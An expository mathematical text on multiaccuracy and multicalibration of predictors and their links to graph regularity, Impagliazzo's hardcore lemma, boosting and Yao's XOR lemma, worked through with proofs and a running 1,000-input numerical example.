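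In their example, the input contains three random bits a, b and c, and the label is the majority of the three. The predictor outputs the majority of a, b and the opposite of c. The class F contains all functions that do not depend on c. Flipping c turns the label into the prediction but does not change the value of any function in F, so every function in F has an advantage of zero.

When a and b are equal, the label and the prediction both equal a. When they differ, the label is c and the prediction is the opposite of c. The predictor is therefore right exactly half the time. Half the inputs with prediction 1 have label 1, and so do half the inputs with prediction 0, so no function of the prediction guesses the label better than a coin flip. But the test that outputs a matches the label three times out of four, which is a correlation of 1/2.

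Geometrically, the labels, the predictor and the test in this example are three points, and the distance between two of them is the fraction of inputs on which they differ. Correlation is then 1 minus twice the distance. The labels and the predictor are 1/2 apart, so their correlation is zero. The test lies midway between them, at distance 1/4 from each, so it has correlation 1/2 with both and does not distinguish them.

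The same picture also covers larger α. A test with correlation α is at distance (1 − α)/2 from the labels. If the predictor fools this test exactly, the test is at the same distance from the predictor. By the triangle inequality, the labels and the predictor are at most 1 − α apart, so their correlation is at least 1 − 2(1 − α) = 2α − 1. This guarantees a correlation of 0.6 for α = 0.8, and nothing for α = 1/2. The paper proves the same bound for predictors with values between 0 and 1, used as randomized guesses, with a further loss of 2ε if the predictor is only multiaccurate up to ε. The loss is another form of the factor of two in Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan's bound on the distance between h and g.

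The failure at 1/2 isn't peculiar to majorities. Take any test f that equals 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and any function r with values 1 and −1 that looks like coin flips to F. Define

g = (2 + f + r)/4 and h = (2 + f − r)/4.

Then g − h = r/2, which no test in F can detect. If h(x) is 0 or 1, then f and r have opposite signs at x, and g(x) is 1/2. If h(x) is 1/2, then f and r are equal, and g(x) is 0 or 1 about equally often. The prediction therefore gives almost no information about the label, although f has correlation about 1/2 with the label.

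### What calibration adds

The majority predictor outputs only 0 and 1, so it would be calibrated only if it were always right, but it is right only half the time. Calibration alone isn't enough. The constant 1/2, for example, is calibrated whenever half the labels are 1, but it doesn't help us guess them. Multiaccuracy and calibration together, however, give a strong agnostic learner. If h is (F, τ)-multiaccurate and τ-calibrated, and we guess 1 when h(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise, then the correlation of our guess with the labels is within 4τ of the best correlation in F.

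The proof by Casacuberta and colleagues compares both correlations with E[|h(x) − 1/2|], the average distance of the predictions from 1/2. Its tests take values between −1 and 1, so the correlation of a test f with the labels is E[f(x)(2g(x) − 1)].

We begin with the test. Adding and subtracting h gives

E[f(2g − 1)] = 2E[f(g − h)] + 2E[f(h − 1/2)].

Multiaccuracy bounds the first term on the right by 2τ. The second is at most 2E[|h − 1/2|] because f lies between −1 and 1. So if some test correlates well with the labels, the predictions cannot all be close to 1/2.

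Now let s(x) be 1 when h(x) ≥ 1/2 and −1 otherwise, so that s is our guess. The same step gives

E[s(2g − 1)] = 2E[s(g − h)] + 2E[s(h − 1/2)].

The last term equals 2E[|h − 1/2|], because s always has the same sign as h − 1/2. The other term involves s, which need not be in F, so multiaccuracy doesn't give a bound on it. But s depends only on the prediction, so we can replace g by its average over the inputs with the same prediction, and calibration then bounds the term below by −2τ. The guess therefore has correlation at least 2E[|h − 1/2|] − 2τ. Every test has correlation at most 2E[|h − 1/2|] + 2τ, so no test's correlation exceeds the guess's by more than 4τ.

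For the predictor that outputs 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B, both errors are zero and E[|h − 1/2|] is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The guess therefore has correlation 0.48, the highest of any test in that example. For the majority predictor, E[|h − 1/2|] is 1/2, which would correspond to perfect guessing, but its calibration error is also 1/2.

Adding calibration to multiaccuracy keeps the number of calls to F of the same order. We can recalibrate a predictor by replacing each prediction with the true rate among the inputs that received it. This lowers the squared error, so we can alternate recalibration with the usual corrections. Recalibrating the majority predictor turns it into the constant 1/2. The test that outputs a then has an advantage of 1/8, and the corrections can resume. Calibration also doubles the density of the hardcore sets that multiaccuracy guarantees.

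### Four levels of access

The medical board's guessing game, from *Outcome Indistinguishability*, gives another way to compare the conditions. Its four versions differ in how much the board can learn about h.

| Level | What the board can see besides the file and outcome | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | The prediction for this patient | Multicalibration |
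| Oracle access | The predictions for any patients it chooses | None of the four |
| Code access | The full description of h | None of the four |

We have already seen that the game without access amounts to multiaccuracy. With sample access, the board's procedure becomes A(x, y, v), where v is the prediction. For each value of v we get a separate test f_v(x) = A(x, 1, v) − A(x, 0, v), and the board's advantage is the absolute value of

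Σ Pr[h(x) = v] · E[f_v(x)(g(x) − v) | h(x) = v],

where the sum runs over all predictions v. The board can now choose the sign of its test separately on each piece, so that errors on different pieces add up instead of cancelling.

In the example with 400 people, a board that knows only whether a patient is in S has no advantage. If it also sees the score, it can guess that the outcome is real when a member of S has score 0.3 and label 1, or score 0.7 and label 0. Each case contributes 1/4 × 0.2, for a total advantage of 0.1. Applying the opposite rule to people outside S raises the total to 0.2.

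With oracle access, the board can compare a patient's prediction with the prediction for an invented patient whose file differs in one entry. A test that sees only the patient's own prediction cannot do this in general. With code access, the board can also examine how h computes its predictions. The correction method still works at these levels, because the bound on the number of corrections requires only that each test succeed against the predictor being corrected. Dwork and colleagues give a general version in which the test may depend on the whole current predictor. With code access, the board has to read the description of h, so the size of h relative to the tests matters. This makes code access a natural setting for supersimulators.

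### Strict multicalibration and graph regularity

The partition theorem requires every test to fail on every large piece. Some versions of multicalibration require less, and Dwork and colleagues call the demanding version strict. Write η_P for the share of the domain that P covers and Δ_P(f) for the advantage of f on P, which is |E[f(x)(g(x) − v) | x in P]|, where v is the prediction on P. The ordinary condition requires

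Σ η_P Δ_P(f) ≤ ε for every f in F,

while the strict one requires

Σ η_P max Δ_P(f) ≤ ε,

with the maximum taken over F separately on each piece. The authors define both with a statistical distance instead of Δ, but the order of the sum and the maximum makes the same difference.

Their example is a square grid, say with 100 rows and 100 columns. In row k, the first k cells have label 1 and the rest have label 0. The predictor outputs k/100 throughout the row, so it is exactly calibrated. For each row, F contains one test, which selects only the cells with label 1 in that row. Because each test selects cells in only one row, its average advantage over the grid is at most 0.0025. If we instead choose the best test for each row, which identifies that row's labels perfectly, the average advantage is about 0.17. The predictor is therefore very nearly multicalibrated in the ordinary sense but far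 from strictly multicalibrated.

Merging helps here too. If we group the rows in tens and give each group its average rate, any one test covers at most a tenth of a piece, and no test has an advantage above 0.03 on any piece. More generally, the authors prove that if a predictor is multicalibrated with error ε, and we round its predictions to a grid of m values so that none moves by more than η, the result is strictly multicalibrated with error at most mε + η. They also observe that earlier algorithms achieved the strict condition, although nobody had named it. The partition theorem also gives the strict condition, with a small extra error from the exempt pieces.

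This distinction underlies the match with graph regularity from the previous section, where multiaccuracy corresponds to weak regularity and strict multicalibration to Szemerédi regularity. Szemerédi regularity takes the worst cut separately for each pair of vertex groups, just as strict multicalibration takes the maximum over F separately on each piece. Ordinary multicalibration also prevents errors on different pieces from cancelling, but it uses the same cut for every piece. Dwork and colleagues used it to arrive at a new condition between weak and Szemerédi regularity, which they call intermediate regularity.

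Despite this match, the efficient multicalibration algorithm does not give an efficient proof of Szemerédi's lemma, whose partitions sometimes need a tower-sized number of groups. Szemerédi's lemma concerns blocks, each consisting of all the pairs from one group of vertices to another. A piece in the multicalibration theorem consists of all the pairs with roughly the same predicted density, and may combine many blocks from different parts of the graph. The edges can look random across the whole piece even when a cut reveals a pattern inside one small block. Merging blocks keeps the number of pieces small, but it loses the block structure that Szemerédi's lemma requires.

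## Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma

In piece B of the 1,000-input example, half the labels are 1 and no test in F predicts them better than a coin flip. We built the example to contain a set of inputs like this, but the hardcore lemma shows that every somewhat hard function has one, and that the harder the function is, the larger the set.

### The statement

In this section, g and the tests take only the values 0 and 1. The accuracy of a test on a set is the fraction of the set on which it equals g. Suppose g is δ-hard for a certain class larger than F, meaning that every function in that class disagrees with g on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Then there is a set of density 2δ on which every test in F has accuracy at most 1/2 + ε.

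*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) gives a version of the lemma that specifies the larger class. Each function in the class evaluates O(log(1/δ)/ε²) functions from F and outputs 1 if the fraction of them that output 1 passes some threshold. Either some function in this class agrees with g on at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs, or g has a hardcore weighting of density at least 2δ.

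The function in the 1,000-input example is 0.26-hard, so the lemma guarantees a hardcore set of 520 inputs. To build one, we take the 400 inputs in B, all 60 inputs in A with label 0, and a random 60 of the 540 inputs in A with label 1. Half the labels in each part of the set are then 1, and the tests still cannot predict labels within either part.

A hardcore set of density greater than 2δ does not always exist. Suppose some function in F errs on exactly a fraction δ of the domain. Its error rate on a set of density d is at most δ/d, even if all its errors fall inside the set. If d is greater than 2δ, this is less than 1/2, so the function does better than random guessing on that set.

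Conversely, a function with a hardcore set is hard. If every test in F errs on at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of a set of density 2δ, then every test in F errs on at least a fraction δ − 2εδ of the whole domain. So a function is δ-hard exactly when it has a hardcore set of density 2δ, apart from the small error and the difference between the two classes.

### Why the errors overlap

Suppose every circuit of a certain size errs on at least 1 per cent of inputs. The lemma gives a single set of 2 per cent of inputs on which all much smaller circuits do little better than guessing, even though the assumption alone seems to allow different circuits to err on different inputs. Luca Trevisan called the result "one of the bits of magic of complexity theory", as Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) report in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*.

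If the functions in F err on disjoint sets of inputs, there may be no hardcore set. For example, suppose the domain is divided into three equal parts and F consists of three functions, each wrong on a different part and right on the other two. Each function errs on a third of the inputs, but exactly two of the three are right on any input. Their average accuracy on any set is therefore 2/3, so at least one of them has accuracy at least 2/3 on that set.

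But a majority vote of the three functions is right on every input. So g is hard for F but not for votes among functions in F, and the lemma doesn't apply. All the classical proofs generalize this observation by showing that if no set is hardcore, we can combine functions in F into one that computes g more accurately than the hardness assumption allows.

### Nisan's proof and the factor of two

Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 paper stated the lemma with density δ and gave two proofs, his own and one by Noam Nisan. Nisan's proof uses the min-max theorem, like the second proof of the regularity lemma. We describe it for density 2δ to show where it falls short.

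One player picks a test in F, the other picks a set of density 2δ, and the first player's payoff is the test's accuracy on the set. A random choice of set amounts to a weighting of density 2δ, in which the weight of an input is the probability that the set contains it. Suppose no such weighting is hardcore. Then for every random choice of set, some test has average accuracy above 1/2 + ε. By the min-max theorem, a single mixture of tests has average accuracy above 1/2 + ε on every set of density 2δ. If inputs are n bits long, sampling about 2n/ε² tests from the mixture gives a short list whose average accuracy is still above 1/2 on every such set.

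Suppose we combine the list by majority vote. On the inputs where the majority is wrong, at most half the tests are right, so their average accuracy there is at most 1/2. These inputs must therefore make up less than 2δ of the domain. But to contradict δ-hardness, we need a function that errs on less than δ of the domain. The majority vote gives a contradiction only if g is 2δ-hard, so the proof yields a hardcore set whose density equals the hardness, rather than twice the hardness.

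Impagliazzo asked whether the factor of two was achievable. Holenstein (2004), in *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement*, showed that it was, by changing only the way the tests are combined:

1. For each input x, let a(x) be the fraction of tests on the list that are right minus the fraction that are wrong.
2. Let S be the 2δ fraction of inputs with the smallest a(x), and let m be the largest value of a(x) in S. Since the average accuracy on S is above 1/2, the average of a(x) over S is positive, and so is m.
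3. On a new input, let v be the fraction of tests that answer 1 minus the fraction that answer 0. Answer 1 with probability 1/2 + v/(2m), clipped to the interval from 0 to 1.

For example, if m is 0.1 and the tests split 53 to 47 in favour of 1, the rule answers 1 with probability 0.8. In general, it is right on x with probability 1/2 + a(x)/(2m), clipped as before. Outside S, a(x) is at least m, so the rule is always right. Inside S, it is right more than half the time on average. Its overall error is therefore less than half of 2δ, which is δ. Some fixed outcome of the coin tosses does at least as well as the average. Fixing that outcome turns the rule into a vote with a threshold that has error less than δ, which contradicts the δ-hardness of g.

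The factor of 2 mattered for the cryptographic problem Holenstein was studying. Two parties share a bit, and an eavesdropper can predict it with probability at most 1 − δ. We would like to treat the bit as completely hidden in a fraction 2δ of cases and known in the rest. A hardcore set of density δ would let us treat it as hidden in only half as many cases.

### Impagliazzo's proof as boosting

Impagliazzo's own proof builds the weighting in rounds, starting with weight 1 on every input. If the current weighting is not hardcore, some test has accuracy above 1/2 + ε under it, and we add that test to a list. We compute each input's margin, which is the number of listed tests that are right on it minus the number that are wrong. Inputs with a margin of zero or less get weight 1, inputs with a large margin get weight 0, and the weight falls gradually in between.

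After O(1/(ε²δ²)) rounds, either we have found a hardcore weighting or the density has dropped below δ. In the second case, a majority vote of the listed tests can be wrong only where the margin is zero or less. All those inputs have weight 1, so the vote is wrong on less than a fraction δ of the domain, which contradicts the hardness of g.

In *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, Klivans and Servedio (2003) recognized this procedure as a boosting algorithm. Like Impagliazzo's procedure, a booster shifts weight towards the examples that its earlier rules got wrong before obtaining the next rule. Conversely, we can use other boosters to prove the hardcore lemma, provided they never concentrate the weight on too few inputs. Blanc and colleagues note that AdaBoost lacks this property, which also explains why it performs poorly on noisy data, where it can put much of its weight on a few mislabelled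 examples.

The connection between boosting and hardcore constructions was useful in both directions. If g is hard for circuits of size s, Impagliazzo's proof gives a weighting that is hardcore for circuits of size about ε²δ²s. With a different booster, Klivans and Servedio replaced δ² by 1/log(1/δ), at the expense of a slightly smaller density. For δ = 0.01, this reduces the loss in circuit size due to δ from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of less than 10. They also used Impagliazzo's construction to speed up a well-known algorithm for learning formulas that are ORs of ANDs. Later, *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) showed that hardcore constructions with the optimal density 2δ give boosters for agnostic learning.

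### A proof from the regularity lemma

In the classical proofs, we assume that no hardcore set exists and derive a contradiction. The regularity lemma gives a direct proof with an explicit weighting. Given a simulator h for g, each input x gets weight |g(x) − h(x)|, the size of the simulator's error at x.

To see why this should work, suppose that h takes only the values 0 and 1, so that the weighting is just the set of inputs where h is wrong. If h has the same average as g, half of these errors have label 1 and half have label 0. A test that h fools must select about equally many errors of each kind. The test is right on the errors with label 1 that it selects and on the errors with label 0 that it doesn't select. Together these make up about half of the errors, so its accuracy is about 1/2.

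In the general proof by Trevisan and colleagues, we apply the regularity lemma to g with allowed error εδ, using the version that gives g and h equal averages. We have to show that the weighting is hardcore and has density at least δ.

For the first part, write 1[f = g] for the function that is 1 where f(x) = g(x) and 0 elsewhere. For every test f and every input,

|g − h| · 1[f = g] = (f − 1/2)(g − h) + |g − h|/2.

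We can check this one case at a time. If g = 1 and f = 1, for instance, both sides equal 1 − h, and if g = 1 and f = 0, both are zero. Now we average over all inputs. The average of f(g − h) is at most εδ because h fools f, and the average of (g − h)/2 is zero because g and h have equal averages. Hence

E[|g − h| · 1[f = g]] ≤ εδ + E[|g − h|]/2.

The accuracy of f under the weighting is the left-hand side divided by the density E[|g − h|]. The accuracy is therefore at most 1/2 + εδ/E[|g − h|], which is at most 1/2 + ε if the density is at least δ.

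The second part uses the hardness of g. For a threshold t drawn uniformly from [0, 1], let h_t(x) be 1 if h(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise. For a fixed x, h_t(x) equals 1 with probability h(x), so it differs from g(x) with probability |g(x) − h(x)|. The average error of h_t over inputs and thresholds is therefore E[|g − h|]. Each h_t is only one comparison more complex than h. If g is δ-hard for functions of that complexity, every h_t errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, so E[|g − h|] is at least δ.

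In the 1,000-input example, let h be 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B.

| Inputs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, label 1 | 540 | 0.1 | 54 |
| A, label 0 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| B, label 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| B, label 0 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |

The two labels have equal weight in each piece, as they should. The total weight is 308, so the density is 0.308. This is more than the guaranteed 0.26 but well below the optimal 0.52. The weighting loses the most density in B, where every input could have weight 1 but has only 1/2. A different weighting that uses a calibrated predictor achieves the optimal density of 2δ.

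The simulator makes on the order of 1/(ε²δ²) calls to F, because the allowed error is εδ rather than ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about a million calls. The function g must be hard for circuits that can make this many calls, while the weighting is hardcore only for single tests.

### From a weighting to a set

To turn a weighting into a set, we include each input independently with probability equal to its weight. The optimal weighting in the 1,000-input example gives weight 1 to the inputs in B and to those in A with label 0, and weight 1/9 to the 540 inputs in A with label 1. The random set then contains about 60 of those 540, so we included 60 of them in the hardcore set of 520.

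On a large domain, the random set almost certainly has close to its expected size, and a fixed test almost certainly has nearly the same accuracy on the set as under the weighting. The chance of a noticeable difference is exponentially small in the size of the set. Unless F is enormous, these chances add up to less than 1 over all the tests in F, so some set works for every test at once. For 100-bit inputs, a weighting of density 0.01 and an allowed change of 0.1 in accuracy, Holenstein's bound covers all circuits with up to about 10²⁰ gates.

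Gopalan and colleagues also interpret a weighting as a recipe for adding noise. We flip the label of an input with weight w with probability (1 − w)/2, so labels with weight 1 stay the same and labels with weight 0 become fair coin flips. In the example, we flip each label 1 in A with probability 4/9, which changes about 240 of the 540. Piece A then has about 300 labels of each kind, and F cannot distinguish the 1,000 labels from coin flips.

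This noise changes 24 per cent of the labels, which is 1/2 − δ. The amount of noise also gives a lower bound on the hardness. Any test in F is wrong on about half the noisy labels, and the noise changed only 24 per cent of them, so the test must be wrong on at least about 26 per cent of the original labels. The harder a function is, the less noise it needs to look random to F, and a function in F itself would need half its labels changed.

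### Is the loss in circuit size necessary?

Every proof above assumes that g is hard for circuits of some size s, but the resulting set is hardcore only for much smaller circuits. The best known bound on their size is about ε²s/log(1/δ). If δ is fixed and ε is 0.01, this is 10,000 times smaller than s, up to a constant factor.

Lu, Tsai and Wu had shown that a factor of ε² is unavoidable for a restricted type of proof that uses the tests only as black boxes. Trevisan asked in 2010 whether the lemma itself requires it, whatever the proof. Blanc and colleagues proved that it does. For every ε and every sufficiently large s, there is a function g with two properties:

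- Every circuit of size s disagrees with g on at least 1 per cent of inputs.
- On every set of constant density, some circuit of size O(ε²s) has accuracy at least 1/2 + ε.

Their proof starts from majority votes and a simpler measure of complexity, the number of input bits a function reads. Let g be the majority of k random bits. A function that reads half the bits agrees with g on less than 80 per cent of inputs, so g is mildly hard for such functions. Yet on every set of constant density, some single bit predicts g with an advantage of order 1/√k.

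To see why, take k = 10,000. The winning side of the vote typically leads by about 80 bits, so an average bit agrees with the result about 50.4 per cent of the time. An adversary who wants to make g hard to predict will choose inputs where the vote is close, but there are too few near-ties to fill a set of constant density. Even among the closest tenth of all votes, the average lead is about 6 bits, so an average bit still agrees with the result 50.03 per cent of the time. With ε of order 1/√k, a function that reads one bit can therefore get advantage ε, although g is hard for functions that read k/2 bits. The ratio of 1 bit to k/2 bits is of order ε².

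To get from bits to circuits, the construction replaces each of the k bits by the output of a separate function on its own block of n bits. The hardest such functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates each. Computing one of them gives the small advantage, and computing most of them gives a good approximation of g. The difficult step is to show that no circuit can do better by computing all k functions approximately than by computing some of them exactly. The functions have to be different because, by a theorem of Uhlig, a circuit can evaluate the same function on many blocks with about as many gates as it needs for one.

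The proof counts circuits to show that a suitable g exists, without constructing one. Lu, Tsai and Wu had thought that a result like this would need circuit lower bounds far beyond current methods, but that obstacle arises only if we want an explicit g. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) gives a simpler proof for almost all parameter ranges of interest. It shows that a randomly chosen junta, a function that depends on only a few of its input bits, demonstrates the loss with high probability.

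### Yao's XOR lemma

Impagliazzo introduced the hardcore lemma to give a new proof of Yao's XOR lemma, which turns a slightly hard function g into one that is almost impossible to predict. The new function takes k independently drawn inputs x₁, …, x_k and outputs the XOR of g(x₁), …, g(x_k), which is 1 if an odd number of these bits are 1.

Suppose g has a hardcore set of density 2δ for circuits of a certain size. There are two cases:

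1. With probability (1 − 2δ)ᵏ, none of the k inputs falls in the hardcore set. A circuit might then predict every label, so we allow it an accuracy of 1.
2. Otherwise at least one input, say xᵢ, falls in the set. Fix all the other inputs. Their labels are now constants, so predicting the XOR amounts to predicting g(xᵢ) or its opposite. With the other inputs built in, the circuit becomes a test on xᵢ alone, so its accuracy is at most 1/2 + ε.

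The overall accuracy is therefore at most

1/2 + (1 − 2δ)ᵏ/2 + ε.

If each label were independently unpredictable with error rate δ, the best guess at the XOR would be right with probability exactly 1/2 + (1 − 2δ)ᵏ/2. So up to ε, the XOR of the labels is as hard to predict as it would be with independent noise. A hardcore set of density δ gives the same formula with δ in place of 2δ. Leaving out ε, the bounds for a 0.01-hard function are as follows.

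| Copies k | Accuracy with density 0.02 | Accuracy with density 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.566 | 0.683 |
| 300 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

Trevisan and colleagues also derive the weaker bound directly from the simulator, without a hardcore set. They write labels as 1 and −1, so that the XOR becomes a product, and split g into (g − h)/2 and (g + h)/2. No test can detect the first part, and the second has average absolute value at most 1 − δ because g is hard. When we multiply out the k factors, the product of the second parts contributes a correlation of at most (1 − δ)ᵏ. Every other term contains an undetectable factor. Grouped by the first position of such a factor, these terms contribute at most εδ, εδ(1 − δ), εδ(1 − δ)² and so on, which add up to at most ε.

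The term ε does not shrink as k grows, and we can make it smaller only by fooling smaller circuits. Taking more copies therefore brings the accuracy closer to 1/2 but does not make the XOR hard for larger circuits. Impagliazzo asked why in his 1995 paper, since the XOR of many copies ought to be at least as hard for circuits of the original size. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues does not settle this, because the XOR lemma might hold without the loss in circuit size even though the hardcore lemma does not. They call a matching result for the XOR lemma a well-known challenge in complexity theory.

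## Hardcore sets from multicalibrated predictors

The best hardcore weighting in the 1,000-input example has density 0.52, but the weighting |g − h| that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan build from a simulator has density only 0.308. A multicalibrated predictor gives one with density 0.52. It also gives a hardcore set in each large piece of the domain, without assuming that g is hard. In the bachelor's thesis *Finding Simple Models of Complex Objects*, Casacuberta Puig (2023) asked which classical theorems become stronger if we start from a multicalibrated predictor. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan published the developed results a year later.

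### What holds on a single piece

Let P be a large piece of a multicalibrated partition, so that no test in F can tell g from a coin of fixed bias v_P on P. Suppose that g and the tests take only the values 0 and 1, and write v for v_P and b for the balance b_P, the smaller of v and 1 − v. If both labels occur in P, three things follow:

- P has a hardcore weighting of density 2b. Every test has accuracy at most 1/2 + ε/(2v(1 − v)) under it.
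- The labels in P look independent of the inputs. Given an input and a label, an observer with slightly less power than F cannot tell whether the label is real or comes from a coin of bias v.
- The inputs with label 1 look like the inputs with label 0. The average of any test over one group is within ε/(v(1 − v)) of its average over the other.

The hardcore weighting gives Impagliazzo's lemma, the independence of the labels gives a theorem about computational entropy, and the similarity of the two groups of inputs gives the dense model theorem.

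The independence of the labels is the guessing game from the first section, played inside P. To prove the other two statements, write E₁[f] for the average of f over the inputs in P with label 1, and E₀[f] for its average over those with label 0. Inputs with label 1 make up a fraction v of P, and g(x) − v equals 1 − v on them. The rest make up a fraction 1 − v, and g(x) − v equals −v on them. Hence

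E[f(x)(g(x) − v) | x in P] = v(1 − v)(E₁[f] − E₀[f]).

Multicalibration bounds the left-hand side by ε in absolute value, so E₁[f] and E₀[f] differ by at most ε/(v(1 − v)).

For the hardcore weighting, we give weight 1 to each input with the rarer label and weight b/(1 − b) to each input with the commoner one. Each label then contributes b to the density, so the density is 2b and the labels are evenly split. A test is right if it outputs 1 on an input with label 1 or 0 on an input with label 0. Its accuracy under the weighting is therefore

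E₁[f]/2 + (1 − E₀[f])/2 = 1/2 + (E₁[f] − E₀[f])/2 ≤ 1/2 + ε/(2v(1 − v)).

With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.52 on piece B and 0.556 on piece A. It is weaker on A because only 60 of the 600 inputs there have label 0. Even a test that selected exactly those 60 inputs would have an advantage of only 0.09 on A, so multicalibration with ε = 0.09 would not rule it out.

The similarity of the two groups also implies that g looks like a coin, because the first equation works in both directions. The independence of the labels implies this too. But the existence of a hardcore weighting is a weaker property. For example, the whole 1,000-input domain, treated as one piece, has an average of 0.74, a balance of 0.26 and a hardcore set of density 0.52. Yet g does not look like a coin of bias 0.74, because the test for A has an advantage of 0.096 against that constant.

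### A hardcore set in every large piece

Combining this argument with the multicalibration theorem gives the strengthened hardcore lemma. For every function g, each piece P of the theorem's partition that covers at least a fraction γ of the domain has a weighting of density 2b_P on which every test in F has accuracy at most

1/2 + ε/(2b_P(1 − b_P)).

The classical lemma assumes that g is δ-hard and gives one hardcore set whose size depends on δ. Here we assume nothing about g, and the size of each hardcore set depends on how evenly g's values are split on its piece.

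The lemma is trivial when g is easy enough to belong to F. In that case g can itself be used as a test on a piece P, where its advantage is E[g(g − v_P)]. This equals v_P(1 − v_P) because g takes only the values 0 and 1. Multicalibration requires this advantage to be at most ε, which makes the accuracy bound above at least 1, so the bound does not limit accuracy on P. If g is outside F but easy on most inputs, the lemma can still be used to find small regions where g is hard.

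In 2008, Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues published a partition theorem with a similar conclusion, but its partition was exponentially complex and it assumed that g was hard. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan show that the older proof did not need the hardness assumption.

In the 1,000-input example, piece A has balance 0.1, so its hardcore set has density 0.2 in A, or 120 inputs. Piece B has balance 0.5, so its hardcore set is all of B. Together, these two sets form the 520-input hardcore set from the previous section.

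### Joining the sets

To recover the classical lemma, we bring back the assumption that g is δ-hard and join the hardcore sets. We first need to know that the pieces have enough balance on average. Consider a circuit that finds the piece containing x, looks up the commoner label on that piece in a table, and outputs it. On each piece P, this circuit is wrong on a fraction b_P of the inputs. If P covers a fraction η_P of the domain, the circuit's overall error is Σ η_P b_P. The circuit needs little more than the calls to F that find the piece, so if g is δ-hard for circuits of this size, then

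Σ η_P b_P ≥ δ.

The hardcore set in each piece P covers a fraction 2b_P of P, so the union of these sets covers a fraction Σ_P 2η_P b_P of the domain. This fraction is at least the optimal density 2δ, apart from a negligible loss from the exempt small pieces.

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan combined distributions instead of sets. They chose a piece with probability proportional to its size and then drew an input from the hardcore distribution on that piece. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* points out a gap in this step. A distribution on 1,000 inputs has density d only if no input has probability above 1/(1,000d), so the most probable input limits the density of the whole distribution.

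In the example, the procedure chooses A with probability 0.6 and spreads it over 120 inputs, so each has probability 0.005. It chooses B with probability 0.4 and spreads it over 400 inputs, so each has probability 0.001. The inputs in A limit the density of the joined distribution to 0.2. In general, this procedure gives a density of twice the smallest balance of any piece it uses, but the lemma needs twice the average balance.

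We can repair the argument by turning each distribution into a set before joining them, as we did above. All 520 inputs then have the same probability, and A receives 23 per cent of the total instead of 60. Alternatively, we can join the weightings themselves, keeping weight 1 on the inputs with the rarer label in every piece. The density of the joined weighting is the average of the pieces' densities, weighted by the pieces' sizes, so it is again at least 2δ.

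The number of calls to F also needed correcting. In the original derivation, the multicalibration error must be as small as ε²δ, because the accuracy bound is weak on unbalanced pieces. The proof discards pieces with balance below εδ, which reduces the density only slightly. On the remaining pieces, the accuracy is at most 1/2 + ε²δ/(εδ) = 1/2 + ε.

According to the later paper, a known multicalibration algorithm needs O(1/τ⁶) calls to reach error τ, partly because it must correct errors on small pieces. Setting τ = ε²δ gives O(1/(ε¹²δ⁶)) calls for the hardcore lemma. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 10²⁴, ignoring the constant. The correction loop we used to prove the multicalibration theorem has a better bound of 4/(γτ²), which is about 4 × 10¹⁵ if we exempt pieces smaller than γ = 10⁻⁷. The proof from the regularity lemma needs only about a million calls, but its hardcore set may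 be only half as dense.

### The optimal weighting

We can have the full density at the lower cost. On a piece where h equals v_P, the weighting used above has a simple formula:

w(x) = |g(x) − h(x)| / max(h(x), 1 − h(x)).

For an input with the rarer label, the numerator and denominator are both 1 − b, so the weight is 1. For an input with the commoner label, the numerator is b, so the weight is b/(1 − b). The formula makes sense for any predictor h, multicalibrated or not. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that w is a hardcore weighting of density at least 2δ, up to a small error, if h satisfies two conditions:

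- h is calibrated over the whole population.
- h satisfies weighted multiaccuracy, which means that |E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) / max(h(x), 1 − h(x))]| ≤ εδ for every f in F.

Multicalibration with small enough error implies both conditions. Weighted multiaccuracy is ordinary multiaccuracy with each error multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2, which is larger where the prediction is close to 1/2.

Calibration gives a lower bound on the density of w. Suppose first that h is exactly calibrated. Among the inputs with prediction v, the two labels have equal total weight and the average weight is 2 min(v, 1 − v), so w has density 2E[min(h, 1 − h)]. Calibration also implies that the rule that answers 1 when h(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise is wrong on exactly an E[min(h, 1 − h)] fraction of the inputs. If g is δ-hard for circuits that can compute this rule, the error is at least δ, so w has density at least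 2δ. If h is only τ/4-calibrated, the density is at least 2δ − τ.

Weighted multiaccuracy makes w hardcore. Since g(x) is 0 or 1, we have |g − h|(2g − 1) = g − h, and therefore

E[f(g − h)/max(h, 1 − h)] = E[w f(2g − 1)].

The right-hand side is the weight of the inputs with label 1 that f selects, minus the weight of the inputs with label 0 that it selects. By assumption, its absolute value is at most εδ for every f in F. If F contains the constant 1, the two labels also have nearly equal total weight. Since f selects nearly equal weight from each, it predicts the label correctly about half the time. More exactly, if w has density d, the accuracy of f is at most 1/2 + 3εδ/(2d), which is at most 1/2 + ε when d is at least 3δ/2.

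Finding such an h takes about as much work as finding a multiaccurate predictor. The correction loop works as before if we multiply each test by 1/max(h, 1 − h), computed from the current prediction. As with ordinary multiaccuracy, we can recalibrate h between corrections without extra calls to F. The total number of calls is O(1/(ε²δ²)), the same as for the older weighting. The version of the lemma in the previous section needs fewer functions from F, only O(log(1/δ)/ε²), but the version here has the advantage of an explicit formula for the weighting.

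The table compares the two weightings on the 1,000-input example, with h equal to 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B.

| Inputs | Number | Weight \|g − h\| | Weight \|g − h\| / max(h, 1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, label 1 | 540 | 0.1 | 0.111 |
| A, label 0 | 60 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B, either label | 400 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Density | | 0.308 | 0.52 |

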